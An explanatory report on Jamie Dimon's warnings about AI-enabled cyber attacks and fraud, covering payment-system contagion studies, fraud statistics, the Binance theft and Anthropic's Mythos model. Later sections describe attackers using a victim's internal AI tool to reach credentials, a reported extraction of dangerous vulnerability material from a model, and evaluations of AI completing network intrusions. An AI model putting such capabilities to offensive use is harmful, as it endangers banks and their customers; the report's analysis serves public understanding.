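# Jamie Dimon on AI-enabled cyber attacks, fraud and bad actors in finance

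## Why does Jamie Dimon rank cyber attack among banking's largest risks?

Jamie Dimon is chairman and chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, which he has run since the start of 2006. Every April he publishes a letter to shareholders about the bank, the economy and public policy. For years he has used these letters to warn of cyber attacks, which are attempts to break into, disable or steal from computer systems, and he now adds that artificial intelligence (AI) makes them more dangerous. He has also warned of fraud and deepfakes (AI-generated sound, images or video meant to pass as a real person). His warnings grew sharper after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

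JPMorgan's size explains much of Dimon's worry. According to his April 2026 shareholder letter, the bank moves nearly $12 trillion a day in more than 120 currencies and safeguards over $41 trillion in assets. It serves 86.6 million American consumers and 7.4 million small businesses. By its own count, it also has a 30.2 percent share of the dollar payments sent over Swift, the messaging network banks use to instruct one another to pay. Thieves want the money and the customer data, while a hostile state might care more about interrupting the payments.

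Many attacks begin by exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up. The software's maker fixes the flaw by issuing a patch, a change to the code, but each customer stays exposed until it installs the patch. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists and the defender can only try to limit the damage. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), shows that the average time between a vulnerability's public disclosure and its first known use in an attack has fallen markedly, which leaves less time for patching. In a growing share of cases, attackers strike on or before the day of disclosure. But attackers do not always need a flaw. The same note cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that most of the intrusions it detected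 used no malicious software and went through authorised routes.

### The claim in the letters

In October 2014, JPMorgan disclosed in a regulatory filing that intruders had compromised its contact details for about 76 million households and 7 million small businesses. The bank said it had found no evidence that the intruders had obtained account numbers, passwords or Social Security numbers.

Dimon's best-known statement on the subject is in his annual letter of April 2019, where he wrote that cyber security "may very well be the biggest threat" to the American financial system. He reasoned that the financial system is interconnected and that its adversaries are clever and persistent. He said the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on protecting itself and its clients, and that more than 3,000 employees worked on this "in some way". In another annual letter, which CBS News reported in *JPMorgan's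 Jamie Dimon on China, immigration and cyber threats*, he described the contest as "an arms race" and called American cyber law "inadequate". He asked for changes that would let banks work with the government in real time, and said that utilities, technology companies and electrical grids were also exposed.

Six pages before the 2019 sentence, in the same letter, Dimon wrote that loans are "still the biggest risk that banks take". JPMorgan lost $5 billion on loans in 2018 and about $24 billion in the worst year of the Great Recession. The two statements can both be true, since a bank takes on credit risk deliberately and charges for it, while a cyber attack comes from outside and might hit the whole system. But Dimon gave no estimate of cyber losses to compare with the $24 billion, so his ranking of cyber risk was a judgement.

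Dimon's concern about cyber attacks is also in some tension with his views on regulation. Supervisors treat cyber attacks as a form of operational risk, along with lawsuits and processing errors, and JPMorgan then held more than $40 billion of equity against operational risk. Dimon thought this excessive and compared the exercise to "looking for shadows on the wall". But he was objecting mostly to a formula that still counted old subprime mortgage products, and holding more equity does not help a bank restart its payment system after an attack.

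Dimon's wording was milder seven years later, in his April 2026 letter, which listed cyber last among eight "larger risks". Geopolitics came "first and foremost", including the wars in Ukraine and Iran, followed by government debt, asset prices, trade, relations with China, private credit and private markets. He gave cyber three sentences, compared with five paragraphs for private credit, which he thought probably posed no systemic risk. He wrote that he had to mention cyber risk because it "remains one of our biggest risks", as it probably does for many other industries, and that AI "will almost surely make this risk worse". He added that the bank invests heavily in protection.

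In 2019 Dimon said cyber attack might be the biggest threat to the American financial system, while in April 2026 he called it one of several big risks to his own bank. This doesn't necessarily mean he now considers the threat smaller, because apart from geopolitics he did not say that the list was in order of importance. Still, quoting the 2019 line as his position in the latest letter overstates what he wrote.

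### How trouble at one bank could spread

Systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one institution spreads and impairs the financial system. Whether a cyber attack poses this risk depends largely on what it damages. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses the standard categories of confidentiality, availability and integrity. The 2014 theft at JPMorgan breached the confidentiality of data. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee worry more about an attack that makes a bank's systems unavailable or corrupts its records so that nobody can trust the balances.

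American banks make large payments to one another through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve operates. Each payment moves reserves, the money that banks keep on deposit at the Fed, from the sender's account to the receiver's. If an attack leaves a large bank unable to send payment instructions, other banks can still pay it, because the Fed credits its account whether or not the bank can see the balance. Reserves then build up in the account because the bank can't send them out.

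When an attack stops a bank from sending payments, its counterparties are soon affected, because banks rely heavily on incoming payments to fund their outgoing ones. A bank that runs short may hold back what it owes to others. Those others cannot tell whether an attack or caution is the reason, so they may hold back payments as well.

Clients may then lose confidence. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that they may withdraw money from parts of the stricken bank that still work, or from healthy banks that rumour has linked to the attack, even though an attack that freezes withdrawals weakens the usual incentive to withdraw before others do. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) adds the risk of fire sales, in which institutions short of cash sell assets in a hurry and prices fall for everyone who holds them.

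### The New York Fed's estimates

Eisenbach and colleagues quantified the sequence using Fedwire payments from 2018, which averaged about $2.8 trillion a day. They deleted one day's outgoing payments from one of the five most active banks, left every other payment unchanged, and recalculated how much each remaining bank would have held at the end of the day. They repeated this for each of the five banks and each day of the year.

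A bank counted as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fell more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days. The standard deviation measures how much the balance normally moves, so "impaired" means unusually short of cash rather than bankrupt.

On average, 6 percent of institutions crossed that line. Excluding the bank under attack, they held 38 percent of bank assets, because the largest banks do so much of their business with one another. *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the journal version, has a lower figure of 31 percent of the network. Either way, losing one bank's payments for one day would leave a large part of the industry short.

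In the staff study's next scenario, banks can react to the attack. A bank stops making payments for the rest of the day once its net outflow passes its 2018 peak. This hoarding barely changed the share of impaired banks, adding about 1 percent to the effect, but banks other than the original victim withheld payments worth an average of three quarters of a day's U.S. economic output. With the victim's own missing payments included, the total could exceed two and a half days' output.

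The combined shortfall in the simulated attack grew from $122 billion after one day to an average of $1 trillion by day five. In a scenario that disabled a technology provider serving several large and medium-sized banks, institutions with 60 percent of bank assets became impaired. An attack on a well-chosen group of domestic banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could also have impaired one of the top five banks on 23 of the year's 250 business days.

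These estimates describe the effects of a successful attack but don't include how likely one is. The basic scenario also leaves out any help from the Fed, but it assumes that the missing money is eventually recovered. If it never were, the most exposed banks would face a solvency problem. At the 95th percentile of affected banks, the shortfall came to 37 percent of tier-1 capital, the core funds available to absorb losses.

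### Reasons to doubt that an attack would spread

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) wrote in *When It Rains, It Pours* that no cyber event had yet had truly systemic consequences for the American financial system. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main American financial regulators, reached a similar conclusion in its 2025 annual report. According to PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI*, the council sees cyber risk as a credible route to a systemic crisis, but incidents have not so far caused major disruption to financial stability.

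A cyberattack that lasted several days and forced a technology provider to take its systems offline may help explain Dimon's ranking. Kotidis and Schreft (2023) studied the attack using confidential payment records in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, but withheld the provider's name and the date. On the first day, banks that depended on the provider sent 46 percent less by value over Fedwire than banks that did not. Yet the attack disrupted only 0.32 percent of all Fedwire payments that day.

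Backups contained much of the disruption. The provider's customers switched to slower, more manual ways of sending payments, and without that switch the disrupted share would have been 0.7 percent. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, and the customers used the extra hours to send some of their larger payments. Banks with no link to the provider were also affected, because money they expected did not arrive. Smaller ones tended to borrow from the Fed's discount window, its standing facility for emergency loans. Larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest drew on their own reserves. Most of these banks then caught up on their own payments after hours, and the disruption spread no further. The final version of the study, published by Kotidis and Schreft in 2025, also found that large banks coped better.

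This is good evidence that contingency plans work, but weaker evidence of what an attack on JPMorgan would do. Ten banks account for 60 percent of Fedwire payments, and the largest of them usually connect to the system directly rather than through a provider. The outage began at the edge of the network, not at its centre, where the New York Fed's simulations begin.

Central bank lending also helps at the centre, up to a point. In Eisenbach and colleagues' model, an attack on a top-five bank during the market panic of early 2020 would have done about 50 percent more damage than in the rest of that year. The estimate started to fall in the second week of March, just as the Fed poured money into the banking system. Banks with more reserves can bear a missing payment for longer. But loans cannot repair corrupted records, and for that case the earlier study raises the possibility of a bank holiday,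 a temporary closure while the victims rebuild their data.

The 2020 result implies that geopolitical conflict, at the top of Dimon's list of risks, and cyber attack, at the bottom, could happen at the same time. An attacker can choose when to strike, and a state that wanted to do harm might well wait for a war or a market crash.

In February 2024, a cyber attack shut down Change Healthcare, a company that handles payments for American health care, and disrupted payments throughout that sector. Fliegelman and Stemp draw lessons for finance from the attack in *The Cyberattack on Change Healthcare*, a brief for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, though they describe the financial system's defences as strong to date.

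On this evidence, Dimon's milder wording of April 2026 is easier to defend. A systemic cyber attack is plausible and would be very costly, but nobody has shown that it is a bigger danger than bad loans, which have caused many banking crises.

### AI and shared software

AI could weaken some of these reassurances. Adrian and colleagues worry that it could increase the scale of attacks, though they do not expect it to bring wholly new kinds. Banks run much of the same software on the same few cloud services, so an attacker with a capable model could find a flaw in a common component and quickly use it against many banks. In the Kotidis and Schreft study, the provider's customers had other channels they could use, and the banks on the other side of each payment were healthy. If one flaw disabled dozens of banks at once, those banks might have neither advantage.

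In May 2026 the IMF thought two things still limited AI-enabled attacks on banks. The most capable AI tools were not yet widely available, and the closed, specialised programs that banks use are harder to attack than open-source code, which anyone can read. It expected both limits to weaken quickly.

By the end of August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, had raised the concern with the G20's finance ministers. He wrote to them as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. His letter also covered government debt, private credit and high asset prices, much as Dimon's had. The Financial Stability Board (2026) called cyber risk the "most immediate concern" raised by the most capable AI models. Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of such models. He urged financial firms to make sure they could respond to and recover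 from an attack, and that their critical technology suppliers were resilient too.

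## How does he say bad actors will use AI, and what does the evidence on fraud show?

In October 2023 Dimon told Bloomberg Television that the biggest negative of AI was "AI being used by bad people to do bad things", and his one example was cyber warfare. Pringle (2023) quotes the passage in *Jamie Dimon says the next generation of employees will work 3.5 days*, and the same phrase is in Bloomberg's post of 2 October, which appears in International Business Times' *Jamie Dimon Sees 3.5-Day Work Week As Result of AI*. Dimon hoped for guardrails but thought they might take time because the technology was so new. In the same interview, he said that thanks to technology, today's children would live to 100 and probably work three and a half days a week.

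In his April 2024 letter, Dimon compared AI with the printing press and electricity, and said the bank had found more than 400 uses for it in areas such as marketing, fraud and risk, as Levitt (2024) reported in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon compares AI's potential impact to electricity*. He also warned of bad actors, his phrase for criminals, hostile states and anyone else who uses technology to do harm. He wrote that they were already using AI to try to get into companies' systems to steal money and intellectual property or simply cause damage. The bank was using AI against them.

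By April 2026 Dimon had lengthened the list, writing that AI would bring serious new risks, "from deepfakes and misinformation to cybersecurity vulnerabilities". He called these risks real but "manageable" if companies, regulators and governments prepare. He seemed about as worried by the response as by the crime. The two worst mistakes he could foresee were overreacting to the first serious incident by regulating away useful innovation, and underreacting and learning nothing from it.

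Dimon was gloomier five pages earlier in the same letter, where he wrote that the misuse of customer data and commerce is likely to get "far worse with AI and agentic commerce", in which AI agents buy and pay on a person's behalf. The warning appears in a passage about products JPMorgan expects to launch over the next two years to give customers control of their personal data and make commerce safer. Dimon also thinks the bank could extend some of its identity and fraud-prevention services to more outside companies. He may well be right about the danger, but his bank also hopes to make money by selling protection against it.

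Over two and a half years, Dimon's examples moved from warfare to break-ins, and then to deception and the misuse of data. He gave no figures for any of them. He also grouped together crimes that work in different ways, and the evidence for each is different.

### Deepfakes, payment scams and stolen identities

Criminals can use deepfakes in several kinds of fraud. In a payment scam, they use a fake voice or face to persuade the victim to send money. In an account takeover, a criminal who already has a customer's personal details deceives the bank by imitating the customer's voice on the phone or face in a video check, then moves the money himself. Criminals also open new accounts under false identities, often to receive money stolen elsewhere. Plenty of fraud of every kind involves no deepfake.

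Better identity checks can stop an account takeover but do little against a payment scam, because the real customer gives the instruction. Agentic commerce could make this distinction less clear. If a fraudulent shop tricks an AI agent that has permission to spend, the customer did not make that particular payment, but nobody impersonated them either.

The best-known deepfake payment fraud took place in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. An employee received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious until the fraudsters arranged a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking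 with head office. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had downloaded existing videos and used AI to add false voices.

Nobody had broken into Arup's systems, and the banks that sent the money were following an employee's genuine instructions. Criminals were posing as executives or suppliers by email to divert company payments long before deepfakes, and the FBI put American losses from such schemes at about $2.8 billion in 2024. The deepfake overcame the employee's suspicion, which an email had failed to do. A phone call to the finance chief on a known number would probably have stopped the fraud.

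### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, received just over a million complaints for 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion. It linked about 22,000 of those complaints (roughly 2 percent) and about $893 million of the losses (roughly 4 percent) to AI.

Other agencies' totals are hard to compare with this one. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, recorded $12.5 billion of reported fraud losses for 2024, including nearly $3 billion lost to impostors. Its database includes complaints from the FBI's centre, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice. The British trade body UK Finance put losses at £1.17 billion for 2024. About £722 million of this was unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, and about £451 million was payments that customers were tricked into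 making. Both bodies sort cases mainly by the type of fraud or the means of payment, so their headline totals don't show what share involved AI.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the arm of the US Treasury that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, has published evidence more relevant to Dimon's concern about deepfakes. In November 2024 it warned that reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since 2023. Many described altered or AI-generated identity documents that criminals had used to get past banks' checks when opening accounts. FinCEN asked banks to label such reports so that it could find them. The alert is good evidence that the practice exists and had grown, but FinCEN did not estimate the total losses.

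The FBI's 4 percent figure could be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a well-written message from a language model looks like one from a person. Criminals may also use AI where victims can't see it, to choose targets, translate scripts or run more conversations at once. Many victims never report anything. Banks, too, can label a deepfake only after recognising it, and they are least likely to catch the most convincing ones.

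It could also be too high, because a complaint about a fraudster who sells shares in an imaginary AI trading system will mention AI whether or not the fraudster used AI to commit the fraud. Even when the label is correct, it doesn't show how much difference the technology made, and in most cases nobody can say. The Arup employee might have paid without the video call, though the initial suspicion suggests otherwise.

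The figures support a weaker claim than Dimon's "far worse". Fraud is large and has been growing, and criminals use AI in some of it, but it is unknown how much of the growth comes from AI. A count that depends on victims noticing the AI will not settle that question, so a low figure does not prove him wrong.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That equals nearly a third of all the losses reported to the FBI's centre for 2025. The FBI blamed North Korea and named a campaign it calls TraderTraitor, Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denies it. The theft seems to fit Dimon's argument, because bad actors, apparently working for a hostile state, deceived a financial company's staff to steal the money.

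In June an engineer on the Binance team that manages wallets, the systems holding customers' cryptocurrency, was trying to install a popular AI coding tool (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*). According to Binance, the engineer clicked on an internet advertisement (Roberts, 2026, *North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer*) and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else worked on the wallets.

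In September they approached a second engineer through a recruitment platform. A supposed project director arranged an interview with someone from human resources, then a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. They asked the engineer to complete a coding test, and its files contained malware that Binance's security tools missed.

On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to send instructions to the service that approves transfers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, they emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other coins. Greig reports that Binance lost time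 because it had to devise a procedure for revoking the attackers' access while the theft was under way.

The company later said that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, while Roberts puts the amount recovered at about $2.5 billion. Binance promised to cover customers' losses and soon replaced 98 percent of the stolen coins.

It is much less clear whether the attackers used AI themselves. Constantin (2026) presents this as fact in the headline, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, but in the article reports only that security experts who spoke to Bloomberg thought the hackers might be using AI models to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees. The experts pointed to how complex and precise the recent attacks had been. Their inference is reasonable, but skilled people with five months to prepare could also produce such an attack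 without AI.

The published accounts also do not establish that the chief executive on the video call was a deepfake. The fraudsters needed one less than those who targeted Arup, whose employee expected to see a particular person. The Binance engineer had never met the head of the invented company, so any plausible stranger could have played the part.

The AI documented in the Binance theft belonged to the victim. According to Binance's report, the attackers used the company's internal AI tool "as a springboard", in the words of The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026), to reach a token, a digital credential that let them deploy software inside its systems. If a tool gives staff access to many internal systems, an intruder can use it to reach them too. Dimon's warnings about bad actors mostly concern the AI that criminals bring with them,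 but this case suggests that a bank should also worry about its own.

The theft is therefore strong evidence for part of what Dimon says, that patient deception can get attackers into a large financial company and that the losses can run to billions. It is weak evidence that AI made the deception possible. It also wasn't a payment scam, because no customer sent the thieves money, and an exchange's internet-connected wallets are not much like a bank's payment system.

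### Who should bear the losses?

Critics also complain that banks warn the public about fraud and then resist paying for the losses. In the United States, the argument has centred on Zelle, a service for sending money instantly between bank accounts. JPMorgan and six other large banks own Early Warning Services, the company that runs Zelle.

American law requires banks to refund most electronic payments that the customer did not authorise. This generally covers cases where a criminal tricks someone into revealing a password and uses it to move the money, but not cases where the criminal tricks the customer into sending the money, for which the bank usually owes nothing. Since 2023 Zelle's rules have also required refunds for some scams in which the criminal poses as a bank or a government agency, but victims of many other payment scams still bear the loss.

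In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Early Warning Services, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. It alleged that customers of the three banks had lost more than $870 million through fraud on Zelle since the service began in 2017. The bureau also alleged that the banks had rushed the network to market with weak identity checks, let known offenders move from one bank to another, and failed to investigate complaints properly. JPMorgan replied that the bureau was exceeding its authority by holding banks responsible for criminals, including romance scammers.

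The bureau dropped the case in March 2025, after the change of administration, and cannot bring the same claims again. No court had ruled on the claims, so the withdrawal does not show whether they were true. In August 2025 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Early Warning Services in state court, alleging that fraudsters had stolen more than $1 billion from Zelle users between 2017 and 2023. She said the company had developed basic safeguards in 2019 but did not use them for years. JPMorgan was not a defendant. Early Warning Services called the suit political and said that almost all Zelle payments go through without any report of fraud.

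Dimon has complained about such penalties more generally. In his April 2026 letter, he wrote that most of the capital banks must hold against operational risk comes from litigation and from regulators' fines and fees, which he called "excessive and punitive". He also described JPMorgan there as a "truly trusted partner" that was continually improving its defences against scams.

The banks' argument has some merit. Many scams start on social media or by telephone, where a bank can't see them. Refunding every deceived customer may also make customers less careful and attract false claims. JPMorgan said that nearly half of the Zelle and wire transfer scams its customers reported in the second half of 2024 had begun on social media. In March 2025 the bank changed its terms to let it block Zelle payments arising from social media contacts.

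But Dimon's own warning weakens the argument that victims are careless. If deepfakes are becoming good enough to fool a finance employee on a video call, it is harder to argue that an ordinary customer who falls for one should have known better. Banks can also see the account receiving the money, which the victim cannot, and that account may have taken in payments from a dozen other victims that week.

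Britain has gone further than the United States. Since October 2024 its banks have had to refund most victims of payment scams up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. The refunds help victims a good deal, but they have not yet clearly reduced the crime. UK Finance reported that losses to such scams rose 12 percent in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier.

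## Why did his warnings sharpen after Anthropic's Mythos model?

Mythos finds vulnerabilities in software, so it bears on Dimon's older warning that bad actors would use AI to break into companies' systems. It has little to do with the tricks behind most fraud. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, but Dimon had already been briefed on it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an interview published on 2 April. In the interview, he said that AI agents make cyber risk "far worse". His shareholder letter, which came out the following week, has three mild sentences on cyber, but he may have finished writing it before the briefing.

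### What Mythos could do

In Mythos's system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in test scores over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous frontier model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) gives more specific launch figures. Opus 4.6 had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said Mythos could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities. In tests, Mythos reproduced a vulnerability and showed how to exploit it on the first attempt in 83.1 percent of cases. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

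Those numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

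The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. JPMorgan is presumably well defended, so the tests don't show whether Mythos could break into it.

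In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. It finished the same network in six of ten attempts and a second network, which the first version had failed to finish, in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done almost as well as Mythos at carrying out a complete attack in the British government's tests, Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*. A month earlier Graham had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to catch up.

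### Why repair lags behind discovery

In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to more than 40 organisations to secure their own code and the open-source software they share. JPMorgan was the only bank among the 11 members Axios listed for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for this work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

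People could not fix the vulnerabilities very quickly. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that software maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to them, or 6 percent. For high and critical flaws in open-source code, longform.social relays Anthropic's estimate of 530 disclosures and 75 patches, or 14 percent. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to disclose flaws more slowly. The programme was only about two months old and many of the disclosures were probably recent, so these percentages may make the maintainers look slower than they were.

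Attackers may gain first because they have less to do. A single flaw can be enough to let them in, whereas a defender has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and get every user to install it. Publishing the patch also helps attackers work out where the flaw was. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had not disclosed most of the flaws Mythos found because only a small fraction had been fixed and criminals would exploit the rest.

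Defenders could gain the advantage over the longer term. Old code contains a limited number of flaws, and a company can use a model like Mythos to check new code before releasing it. Amodei argues that Mythos can also write code that is more secure from the start. But software keeps changing, and a better model may find flaws that an earlier one missed.

Dimon also expects cybersecurity to get worse before it gets better. In April he said AI tools could eventually help companies defend themselves but were making them more vulnerable first, according to the CNBC report carried in Ground News' *Jamie Dimon says Anthropic's Mythos reveals 'a lot more vulnerabilities' for cyberattacks*. In May he called the added risk "a temporary thing", Banking Dive reported.

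Dimon thought JPMorgan could probably deal with the vulnerabilities in its own applications in "a year or so", according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. At the same event, Amodei guessed that other AI companies were up to three months behind Anthropic and Chinese models six to 12 months behind. He said that was roughly how long everyone had to make repairs. If both men were right, the largest American bank would still be repairing its software when rivals' models caught up with Mythos. Smaller companies would probably need longer.

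### What Dimon said from April to October

On JPMorgan's earnings call of 14 April, Dimon said the bank was testing Mythos and that the model "does create additional vulnerabilities". CNBC's headline quoted him as saying "a lot more vulnerabilities". American Banker later wrote that he had played down the risks of advanced AI on the call.

Dimon's words, quoted in Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*, mostly contradict that. He said AI had "made it worse" and "made it harder". StockStory reports that he also called cyber "our largest risk" on the call, a stronger phrase than "one of our biggest risks" in his letter. He thought JPMorgan was "very well protected" and was reassuring about banks in general, but he added that some of what banks rely on was less well protected. American Banker may have had that calm tone in mind. Goldman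 Sachs chief executive David Solomon came closer to playing the matter down when he said of his bank's attention to cyber risk that there was "nothing new in that focus".

Two weeks later, on 28 April, Dimon was asked for his top concerns on a live podcast at an investment conference in Oslo. He immediately answered "Cyber", and explained that the "bad guys" would get better at finding vulnerabilities. *For years, the risk Jamie Dimon was most concerned about was geopolitics* (Pringle, 2026) treats this as a shift, since geopolitics had been his usual answer and had come first in his letter that month. The shift was partial, because when the conversation turned to longer-term dangers to the free world, he went back to the wars in Ukraine and Iran and the risk of a divided West.

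On 5 May Dimon shared a stage with Amodei at an Anthropic event in New York. The moderator, Andrew Ross Sorkin, asked whether the "freakout" over AI-enabled cyber attacks was warranted. Dimon replied that cyber had been the bank's biggest risk for years, and he called the new danger "very high risk". He said he had warned before Mythos came out that AI would make cyber risk worse. His earlier letters did contain that warning, but he had already been briefed on Mythos when his April 2026 letter appeared.

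Amodei said Anthropic had found almost 300 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser with Mythos. Its previous model, three months earlier, had found about 20 according to Lichtenberg's account of the event, or about 30 according to American Banker's.

Dimon described how fast banks now need to install patches. People once had "a week or two," he said, and "Now you say it's got to be like minutes." Few large companies work that fast, because a rushed change can also do damage. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

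Dimon made his most striking comparison on 15 July, at a summit in Pennsylvania hosted by Senator Dave McCormick. He called the risks a "real issue" and said access had to be controlled because "you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos". Reuters' *JPMorgan CEO Dimon says Anthropic’s Mythos AI risks are a ‘real issue’* (2026) adds that he thought the government was on top of it. The comparison conveys how much power one person might gain, but it leaves out the defensive use that Dimon had praised in May. JPMorgan was using Mythos to look for flaws in its own systems.

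On 6 October, Dimon told Bloomberg Television that AI cyber risk had risen tenfold after Mythos, according to The News International's *Jamie Dimon warns Anthropic Mythos sent AI cyber risk up ‘10-fold’* (2026).

### Ten times what?

Dimon did not say what he was measuring. The News International applies the figure to AI-related cyber risk. In 杨's Chinese account of the interview, *摩根大通CEO：Anthropic“Mythos”模型问世后，AI风险飙升10倍*, Dimon says the risk brought by AI rose tenfold. On either reading, he was talking about AI's contribution, which is a smaller claim than a tenfold rise in all cyber risk. For example, if AI had accounted for a tenth of all cyber risk before Mythos, a tenfold rise in AI's contribution would increase the total by 90%.

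The count of Firefox vulnerabilities rose about tenfold, from 20 or 30 to almost 300, but no report links Dimon's figure to that increase. A count of flaws would also be a poor measure of danger, because the expected loss depends on how long each flaw stays open and how likely someone is to exploit it in that time.

A hypothetical bank learns of 100 serious flaws a year and needs 30 days to repair each one. On any given day, each open flaw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a successful attack, which would cost $10 million. The bank then has 3,000 "flaw-days" of exposure a year (100 flaws times 30 days) and an expected annual loss of $300,000. The table shows what happens when the number of known flaws rises tenfold.

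| Invented case | Known flaws a year | Days to repair | Daily chance of attack per flaw | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | $300,000 |
| Repair keeps pace | 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | $300,000 |
| Repair does not speed up | 1,000 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | $3 million |
| Repair keeps pace, but attackers improve | 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | $3 million |

Ten times as many known flaws can therefore leave the expected loss unchanged if the bank repairs them ten times as fast. The last row should worry Dimon, because there the bank does everything right and still loses ten times as much. The calculation is crude because it treats every flaw as equally dangerous and leaves out the chance that one flaw in shared software exposes many banks on the same day.

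The patching figures show that repairs to open-source software have not kept pace. That supports Dimon's belief that the risk has gone up, but not his choice of ten rather than three or 30. He probably used the number to mean "a lot".

He also told Bloomberg that AI "created vulnerabilities that we didn't know about". "Exposed" would be more accurate for most of what Mythos has found. The OpenBSD flaw dates from the 1990s, long before programmers had AI tools to write code. AI does create some vulnerabilities, because the code programmers now write with it contains mistakes and because companies give AI agents access to their systems. The attackers in the Binance theft used an internal tool of this kind.

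Dimon's forecast in May that the danger would be temporary may prove right if AI mainly exposes old flaws, because companies can work through the backlog. But if AI keeps adding new flaws, the work has no obvious end.

### Who should have access?

Dimon supports controlled release. At the May event he said the right thing was for Anthropic to give people "a chance to study it" and make plans. American Banker reported this as praise for what Anthropic had done, while Banking Dive reported it as a request for more detail about the model. He also wanted the big banks to work together to patch the open-source programs they all use.

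On 12 June the American government went further than Anthropic had, ordering the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone's access. Quartz traces the order to Amazon researchers, who had documented a way to get dangerous material about software vulnerabilities out of Fable 5. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The wider restrictions ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had added safeguards.

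Dimon defended the government's limits in July. He said their purpose was "to make sure when we roll out this stuff" that someone controls it, not to keep small banks out, according to FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’*.

That addresses motive, but the objection is mostly about effect. JPMorgan had Mythos from the start, which gives it an advantage over competitors that don't have it. FStech reports that many British and European banks still had no access in July. Harriet Rees, chief information officer of the British bank Starling, complained that the main banks in Britain with access were local operations of American lenders. In the United States, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access.

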